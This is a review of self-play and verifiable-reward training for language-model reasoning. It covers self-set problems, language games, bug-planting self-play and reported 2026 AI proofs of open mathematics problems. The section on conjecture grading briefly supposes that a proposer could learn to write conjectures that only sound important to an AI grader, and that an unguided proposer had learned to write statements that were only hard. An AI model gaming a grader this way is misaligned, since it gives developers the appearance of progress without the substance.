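
On AppWorld, training on self-set tasks scored within three points of training on human-written tasks, which took five months of work to produce. Without checkpoints, the AppWorld score was 45.8%. The combined training did best everywhere, though it ran for 200 more steps than training on the human-written tasks alone.

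Explorer-Zero breaks tasks into steps, but it doesn't aim at particular targets. It rewards its proposer for a solve rate near one half, more checkpoints and a variety of actions, so a developer has no direct way to steer the model toward learning a specific job.

### Which statements are worth proving?

Human-written targets guide SGS. They are easier to produce than ordinary training problems because they need a precise statement but no answer. In principle, they could include open problems, but Dong and Ma doubt that there are enough of these for a model to learn from by reinforcement learning alone, which is one reason they generate conjectures.

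Even with targets, people had to decide what a good stepping stone looks like. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, identified flaws in the generated problems, and wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down problems with those flaws. Because the guide never learns, they expect it to be inadequate for the hardest problems, where the kind of statement that helps will change as the solver improves.

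The fitted curve also levels off with about 1,100 of the 3,323 targets unsolved. Some of these may be false statements that the filters missed, so the figure doesn't show how many the method itself failed to solve. But SGS was meant to keep learning for as long as it had compute, and the curve suggests that it too would eventually stall.

Without targets, a system can prove ever more theorems and still learn little of value. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse this by treating theorems as points in a network. Two theorems are linked if every prover of a given type would succeed on them about equally often. The proposer moves at random from known theorems to linked ones. They prove that, under some assumptions about how well the solver learns, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if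 every finite set of theorems has enough links leading out of it.

That growth could consist entirely of longer and longer sums, so Chen and Li propose also counting the theorems within a few links of what the solver knows. A solver that knows six theorems spread across two fields has more theorems within a few links than one that knows six closely related theorems. This measure rewards breadth, but a theorem can be far from everything the solver knows and still be of no interest.

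*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding a learner for reaching new places works well in a maze, but that in mathematics only some new statements are interesting. It suggests choosing a simple and natural class of problems and basing the reward on the ability to solve them, which is close to what SGS does with its targets. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) uses a more practical test. It checks whether a discovered theorem, supplied as a lemma, helps a language model find other proofs. Minimo's longest conjecture would probably fail this test.

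Computer programs raise the same issue, since a specification with no requirements is easy to satisfy. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trains a model to write specifications and then programs that provably meet them. A filter rejects empty specifications, and a new specification joins the pool of seeds only if it differs from the others and the solver has at least once written a program that meets it. The model's score on one set of verification problems rose from 26.6% to 81.5% when it trained for that set. After practising on variations of those problems, it scored 36.2% and 17.2% on two other sets.

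For research mathematics, *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses an AI reviewer to grade each conjecture from 1 to 3 on how many experts would care, how ambitious it is and whether it needs new ideas. The reviewer can search the literature and run calculations, but no proof checker can confirm its grades. A proposer trained on these grades might learn to write conjectures that only sound important, much as the unguided proposer learned to write statements that were only hard.

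## Training reasoning by playing language games

To reward a proposer, its designer has to decide what makes a problem useful, whereas a player in a game can be rewarded just for winning. Several groups have therefore returned to training against an opponent, this time with language models playing games in text. They hope that learning to win at poker or a word game will also make a model better at mathematics.

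### Adversarial Taboo

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) introduced the game Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. If the word is "umbrella", the attacker might ask what the defender takes along on a rainy day. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it, winning if the guess is correct and losing if it is wrong. A program can decide the winner by checking the text for the word, and every new word makes a new game.

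In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two models on this game with a list of 50,000 words. The models couldn't reliably follow the rules at first, so they began by imitating games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then went through three rounds of self-play, learning from the winners' moves. It also trained on general instructions and answers to keep its other abilities.

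The smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, improved from an average of 49.2% on eight benchmarks to 50.2% after imitation and 52.6% after self-play. A model that imitated GPT-4 and then trained only on the general instructions reached 51.2%, so self-play accounts for about 1.4 points of the gain. For the larger model, Baichuan-2-13B, the same comparison gives about one point. The gains are small, but both models improved in every round.

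### SPIRAL

SPIRAL, by Liu and colleagues, uses three simple games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one of three cards and bets on having the higher card. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources they value differently.

One model plays both sides. On each turn it reads the game state and its role, writes out its reasoning and then gives a move, which a program carries out. When the game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Each player's reward applies to all the text it wrote during the game, including the reasoning.

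The two roles may not have equal chances, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average b of the rewards for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, it computes

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

where A is the advantage. By the end of training, the first player won 62.4% of self-play games and the second 37.6%. If there were no draws, the average rewards would be about +0.25 and −0.25. A win would then have an advantage of 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side. Without these separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

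The March 2026 version reports results for five starting models. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks and two tests of general reasoning. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate winning games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Untrained | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
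| OctoThinker-8B | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained about as much in general reasoning as in mathematics. Its average rose from 38.9% to 49.3% on the two general reasoning benchmarks and from 32.4% to 42.9% on the six mathematics benchmarks. The run took 400 steps, or about 200 GPU-hours.

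Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opponent has to improve. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone, against different opponents. Self-play raised its average to 43.4%. Training against a fixed Gemini model left it at 33.4%, slightly below the untrained model, and training against a fixed Mistral model lowered it to 29.6%. Against Gemini, the learner won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, it won between 50% and 53% of its games against a slightly earlier copy of itself throughout training.

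The evenness of the odds can't fully explain this difference. At a win rate of 37.5% or 62.5%, the variance of the result is 0.234, close to the maximum of 0.25, so Gemini was a well-matched opponent for much of the run. Liu and colleagues think the learner learned to exploit particular patterns in Gemini's play. If so, having an opponent that keeps changing matters more than having exactly even odds.

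Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, argue that self-play can also teach habits that are useless elsewhere. A reward for winning reinforces "a king beats a queen" as readily as working through the possible cases. They had GPT-4 score the reasoning in each game for how general it was (φ, from 0 to 1) and how well it developed over the game (ψ, from −1 to 1). The advantage then became

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

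With this change, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 50% to 60% on AMC, while Stratagem's rerun of SPIRAL scored 45%, below the untrained model. AMC scores are in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions, so the drop amounts to only two fewer right answers. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, the rerun gained 18 points. The rerun shows how much SPIRAL's result can vary between benchmarks, but doesn't refute it. Part of Stratagem's reward also depends on a stronger model's judgement, so it lacks some of the appeal of self-play.

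### From competition to cooperation

Most conversations are not contests. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) introduced a negotiation game in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each player knows only how much the items are worth to it. The players discuss a deal, and then each privately submits the items it expects to receive. If the two submissions don't add up to the whole collection, both players score zero.

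Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied how competitive this game was. If a player's items are worth X to it and the other player's items are worth Y to their owner, the player's reward is

X + λY

The original game has λ = 0. Setting λ to 1 makes the game fully cooperative, and setting it to −1 makes it strictly competitive. In each of up to ten rounds, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself and then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores.

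Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, even though its theoretical guarantees apply to strictly competitive games. The model trained on that version did not improve against GPT-4, and it failed to reach a deal in about 95% of its preliminary games with people. In the other versions, the model's average score in games with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 (original) and from 4.6 to 11.6 (cooperative).

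The strictly competitive model had learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own. Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the model gets one book and both hats. The model submits two books and a ball. A copy of itself makes the same mistake, so the two submissions still add up to the available items. A person would correctly submit two books and a ball too. The total would then be four books and no hats, and the deal would fail. Liao and colleagues think few strictly competitive games produced a positive reward, so training could amplify a strange strategy that happened to work.

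In the successful versions, the model mostly learned to complete the game. In the original version, the share of self-play games that ended in a deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Among the deals it made with people, however, later versions of the model scored no better than earlier ones. It had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but showed little sign of having learned to bargain.

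### Writing tests and planting bugs

A contest can also be closer to the work a model is meant to do. In *Code-A1* (2026), one model writes programs and is rewarded for passing tests, while another writes the tests and is rewarded for exposing faults. The models are separate because a single model in both roles can make passing easy by writing trivial tests. The resulting programs were as good as or better than those of models trained on human-written tests. *ACE* (2026) uses a single model for both roles, but its tester writes only test inputs, and training relies on how the candidate programs behave when run.

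In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model plant bugs in real software and then repair them. In the first role, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests and breaks some of the code. It also weakens the tests so they no longer detect the bug. A program checks that the bug makes tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it. In the second role, the model sees the broken code and the missing tests, and must make all the tests pass. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new task.

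The repairer gets +1 for success and −1 for failure. If s is its solve rate, the bug-planter's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A bug that the model repairs in two of eight attempts therefore earns a reward of 0.55. As in Absolute Zero, setting impossible tasks isn't rewarded, so the two roles are not true opponents.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The self-play model consistently scored higher than one trained on the same software with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, and the model had not seen such descriptions in self-play, so its skill transferred to some extent, but only from one kind of bug-fixing to another.

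Adjusting the difficulty contributed little to this success. The results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded the bug-planter only for passing the checks. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well, which suggests that the model benefited from new bugs or from practice at creating them. The model tended to make trivial one-line changes when told simply to introduce a bug, so the researchers told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

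### Does skill at a game transfer?

Unlike AlphaZero, whose reward measured the skill its designers wanted, SPIRAL rewards skill at three small games, so the training is worthwhile only if that skill carries over to other tasks. The games also offer limited difficulty. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe is a draw, and Kuhn poker has only three cards, so a good player soon has little left to learn. Liu and colleagues report that gains began to level off in long runs. A richer game would stay challenging for longer, but excelling at it might not help with algebra.

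Liu and colleagues looked for signs that the model's reasoning habits transferred from poker to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of its poker games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results are consistent with transfer, but mathematics training might produce the same habits.

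A better test is whether games help more than a short period of ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a standard set of mathematics problems, it averaged 46.0% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for SPIRAL. Mathematics training did slightly better even on the two general tests, at 50.3% against 49.3%. Playing the games after the mathematics training raised the eight-benchmark average to 48.1%. This is the best sign that games add something different, but the researchers did not compare it with a run that continued training on mathematics.

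Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) provide a useful control in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained game-playing programs by self-play on four board games, including Connect Four, and turned the programs' searches into written explanations of good moves. One copy of a language model learned from these explanations, and a second learned in the same way from a simple fixed-rule program that did no search. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

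| Starting model | Untrained | Simple program | Self-play search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the simple program produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore didn't require expert play or self-play.

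Some of the gain from SPIRAL may not have required better reasoning. Molfetta and colleagues measured 24.1% for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while Liu and colleagues' scores for the same model on the same six benchmarks average 32.4%. Differences in how the two groups ran the tests changed the result by about eight points, nearly as much as SPIRAL did. At the start of SPIRAL's training, games averaged only 1.69 moves, although winning tic-tac-toe takes at least five. Many early games probably ended because the model made an invalid move or gave its answer in the wrong form, and learning to avoid such mistakes would help on almost any test.

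Experiments with random rewards are another reason for caution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Llama models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent improvement to the model adapting to the prompt's format and remembering the benchmark. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can also reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

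SPIRAL's gains can't all be of this kind. Training against fixed opponents, with the same game and starting model, did not raise the average, and the Llama-based OctoThinker-8B gained eight points from SPIRAL. Self-play appears to be a good way to train on these games. But the gains don't exceed what ordinary mathematics training gives the same base model, and they are much smaller for models that already reason well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, gained only 1.4 points.

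## Does a finite supply cap reasoning near human level?

Neither self-set problems nor language games have given language models what an equal opponent gives a Go program, namely tasks that stay difficult however strong it gets. This suggests a pessimistic argument about verifiable-reward training:

1. A model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.
2. People can supply few such problems beyond their own level.
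3. No automatic generator fills the gap.
4. A model's skill does not reach past the difficulty of the problems it trained on.

If all four premises are true, a model that catches up with the people who write its problems has nothing left to learn from, and its reasoning stalls near human level.

The conclusion is false in mathematics. In 2026, AI models proved results that specialists had failed to prove for decades. At least one premise must therefore be wrong for mathematics. Which one matters, because the others may still limit models in other fields.

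### How well the premises hold up

Under GRPO, models learn almost nothing from problems they always or never solve, but changing a problem's difficulty can make it useful. Starting the model from a faulty partial solution makes an easy problem hard again, and a hint or more time to think can make an unsolved one solvable. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that letting the model think for much longer, towards the end of the project, gave surprising gains.

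People struggle to write problems beyond their own level when each problem needs an answer key. For FrontierMath, each problem's writer had to work out the answer, and 42% of the problems contained errors. But people can state problems they can't solve, and Lean can check a proof that no person could have found.

"Human level" is vague, too. A published theorem may have taken its author years, and the literature contains methods from more fields than any one person knows. A model that learned to prove every published theorem on its own would be far better than any individual mathematician by the time it ran out of problems with known solutions.

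Published experiments give some support to the premise that no generator makes up for the limited supply of problems. Rule-based generators can keep raising the difficulty, but they cover few kinds of problem. Even Self-Guided Self-Play, which aims its problems at unsolved targets, was levelling off with about a third of the targets unproved. The argument that a closed loop can't add information doesn't show that such plateaus are inevitable when a program checks the answers. Nearly all the experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of what a leading laboratory could achieve.

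The weakest premise looks to be that a model's skill stays within the difficulty of its training problems. Small gains in reliability on each step of a long argument multiply. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, each no harder than problems the model has practised, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Practice on ordinary problems could make a model capable of proofs far longer than any in its training set. This practice would not help if one of the steps needed an idea that the model never tries.

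### New abilities or greater reliability?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether verifiable-reward training can give a model such ideas. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models, allowing each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. For many of the trained models, the training problems came only from GSM8K and MATH. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, for example, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

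The starting models could already produce the kinds of solutions that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more likely to find solutions within its existing range, and often shrinks that range. Imitating a stronger teacher, by contrast, gave models new ways of reasoning.

Researchers at Nvidia soon reached the opposite conclusion with ProRL, an unusually long training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On many tasks the trained model beat the starting model no matter how many attempts each had, and it solved some that the starting model always failed. It improved most on tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

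Both results can be right. A model that already solves many MATH problems will mostly gain reliability rather than solve new kinds of problems, whereas a model that can't do a certain kind of puzzle has a new skill to learn. The disagreement is also partly about whether to call an improvement a new ability or a more reliable old one. If a model finds a solution once in 100,000 attempts, 256 attempts have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. If training raises the success rate to one in ten, 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed, so in practice the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve before.

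Later work has found where some of the loss occurs. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could measure what share of them a model finds. They studied two training runs, one with GRPO and one with PPO, an older algorithm.

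| Run and stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, untrained | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, the range of solutions first grew and then shrank. Much of the early growth probably came from learning the required format, which the untrained model followed in fewer than 3% of answers. By step 275, pass@256 was still above its starting value but far below its peak. Whether training appears to widen or narrow a model's abilities therefore depends on where the comparison starts.

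Most of the narrowing happened at the first move. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for instance, a player can begin with "4 ×" and continue to 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7, but other solutions begin differently. By the end of the PPO run, the model had almost stopped using some openings, and it completed solutions that begin with them in only 1.8% of attempts. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, the figure rose to 21.2%, compared with 11.3% with the same help at the earlier stage of training.

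Some of the lost variety could be recovered. Zhou and Li blended some layers of the late PPO model with the same layers from step 50, which increased the share of solutions it found by 37% without lowering pass@1. A model trained on written solutions kept more than twice as much variety. On longer mathematics problems, the models also had more trouble carrying out a solution they had started.

A teacher can extend the range further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated attempts to find problems near or beyond the limit of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solution methods reliable. This raised pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. In this form, the method would not work for the strongest models, because they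 have no stronger teacher.

Even if Yue and colleagues' conclusion held for every model, the limit would be what the starting model can already produce, even if rarely, and that need not be close to human level. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature might have a small chance of combining two distant results in a way nobody has tried, and further training could make such combinations more common.

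### The open problems solved in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems, including some in coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, produced the results. The tokens it needed to find the solutions would have cost customers about $2,000 in total.

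On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers with an internal model's results on 372 open problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean certificates accompany 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

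One paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of the zeta function all have real part ½. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. The model proved that none exceeds 7/8, and symmetry then rules out anything below 1/8. As a result, the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

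The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists others in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving slightly on a standard approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. It also found a way to multiply integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. It proved the opposite of what most experts expected on a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007.

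Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof checkers.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

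Human help can't explain all of this. Alpöge was closely involved in the Riemann proof, but Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. Most of them didn't need extraordinary amounts of computing either. They averaged about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000 per result, whereas OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on an earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The 7/8 result was an exception, since it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

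The October results could still reflect only the open problems that happened to suit AI, since the model made no progress on nine out of ten. The Riemann hypothesis is much harder to dismiss in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, makes this point in a comment in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. People had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in about 2035.

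The models have not surpassed mathematicians at everything. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its central construction was bizarre. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct but does not measure how well it is explained.

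### Which premise failed?

The laboratories have said little in public about how they trained these models. The Decoder describes OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoning system developed with reinforcement learning. Willison relays a note from OpenAI's Noam Brown that the company had not trained the model specifically for the contest, whereas earlier AI systems for Go or poker were trained for those games. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that the methods were meant to improve reasoning in many fields. Critics complained at the time that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture or training data.

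The October release did not settle the matter. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that outsiders had no access to the model and that OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten results. Prompts are available for the same ten. The summaries and prompts help explain how the model worked on a problem, but not which problems it had trained on. The Riemann proof is fully open to inspection, but it does not show how the model learned mathematics.

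The 2026 results therefore refute the conclusion for mathematics, but they don't show which premise is false. The laboratories might have bought enough research-level problems, which would mean people can supply more problems than the argument allows. They might have built better generators than any published one. Or practice on ordinary problems, together with longer thinking, might have been enough to reach results well beyond the training set.

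Some signs suggest that human methods carried over to new problems. Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts that a favourite technique of his, from a paper with Sabine Braun that Hannah Alpert later extended, appears in the model's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a smooth space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Similarly, the paper with the 7/8 result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One would expect this from a model that learned its techniques from human papers and applied them more widely than people had, but a model that had also practised on extremely hard problems might do the same.

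### Unsolved problems as training material

An unsolved problem can be used for training if a program can check a solution that nobody has seen before. Epoch AI writes such programs for its set of open problems. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Finding one is very hard, but a program can check a candidate just by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

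Most open problems require a proof instead, which Lean can check. People then have to supply only the statement, whereas an answer key would require somebody to find the proof first. The formal statement of the 7/8 result takes nine lines, and the paper that proves it runs to 199 pages.

Writing a precise statement can still take work. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, about five or six a month. Some had been solved years earlier but not recorded as solved on the website.

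The larger difficulty is that there are too few suitable problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models rank by importance, draws on a pool of 1,273 problems. At DeepSeek's rate of 32 problems per step, that pool would last 40 steps, and OpenAI's 4,000 problems would last 125 steps. If only the 372 with published results gave mixed groups, they would fill about 12 steps, and a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would have to use each of them nearly 900 times. Tan and colleagues saw overfitting when they used problems 100 times.

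Open problems could provide much more training material if they were used to generate new problems. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open but solved in some cases, and those cases are easier problems of the same kind. A long proof also contains many lemmas, each a problem with a known solution.

Checking is much slower without a formal proof. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. By October, 42% of the company's results had complete Lean certificates. Having mathematicians read every attempt in a training run would be impractical, since a single step at DeepSeek's settings produces 512 attempts.

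### A hard limit or a rising cost?

The evidence from mathematics is more consistent with a rising cost than with a hard cap, which no amount of money could overcome. Leech and colleagues estimate that each attempt at an open problem cost $100 to $1,000 for the October results. At that rate, 16 attempts at a problem would cost $1,600 to $16,000, and a step with 32 problems would cost about $51,000 to $512,000. A run of 10,400 steps would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $5 billion. If only 9% of the problems gave mixed results and the program discarded the rest, the total would be about 11 times as high, or $6 billion to $57 billion.

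OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, so it could afford the lower figure but not the higher one. The estimate is crude, because it uses retail prices and assumes that training attempts would be as long as the successful ones in October. A developer would also mix in many cheaper problems. Still, the estimate shows how a finite budget could slow progress well before the supply of problems ran out. Buying new tasks at hundreds or thousands of dollars each would raise the total cost but not change its order of magnitude.

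### Fields without exact rules

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, is betting that AI can far surpass people by learning from its own experience, without human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's startup raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. It plans to build superintelligence using reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind used it for games. Its cofounders include Wojciech Czarnecki, who led the spinning-top study of games, and Alexandre Laterre, who led the work on Ranked Reward.

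AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent for this approach, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner. AlphaStar, which three of the new cofounders worked on with Silver, played the more complicated StarCraft II and started by imitating people. The mathematical results of 2026 don't test Silver's idea, because the language models that produced them had first learned from human writing.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also wants AI to learn from experience, but he and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any learner or simulator, so a learner's approximate understanding of it will always need updating. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that never stop learning.

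This objection is weak in formal mathematics, where the axioms are exact and a theorem that a model proves in training is also true outside it. It is more serious for the replica offices and websites that AI companies buy. A model could learn to handle every customer in a simulated shop and still do badly with real ones, who complain for reasons the simulator's designers never thought of.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has stressed that many valuable tasks can't be repeated cheaply in parallel. GRPO compares 16 attempts at the same task, and a mathematics problem is the same each time. A model learning to run a real shop for a year would need 16 similar shops, or 16 years with one shop whose customers and competitors kept changing. Profit makes the result easy to check, but each result takes a year to arrive, costs a lot of money and depends partly on luck.

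A simulator can make attempts quick and easy to repeat, but only by leaving out some of the complexity that Sutton thinks a learner must face. How much this matters depends on the field. Programming is closer to mathematics than to running a shop, because software is easy to copy and rerun. A drug trial can't be sped up this way, because patients take time to respond.

Other work has no clear score. Alexander Wei, another member of OpenAI's olympiad team, told Scientific American that many of the tasks a more general AI would face are loosely specified and hard to judge. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. Much of law, politics and business strategy can't be tested that way. A model could write thousands of questions about these subjects in an hour, but no program could reliably grade the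 answers, and experts often disagree about them.
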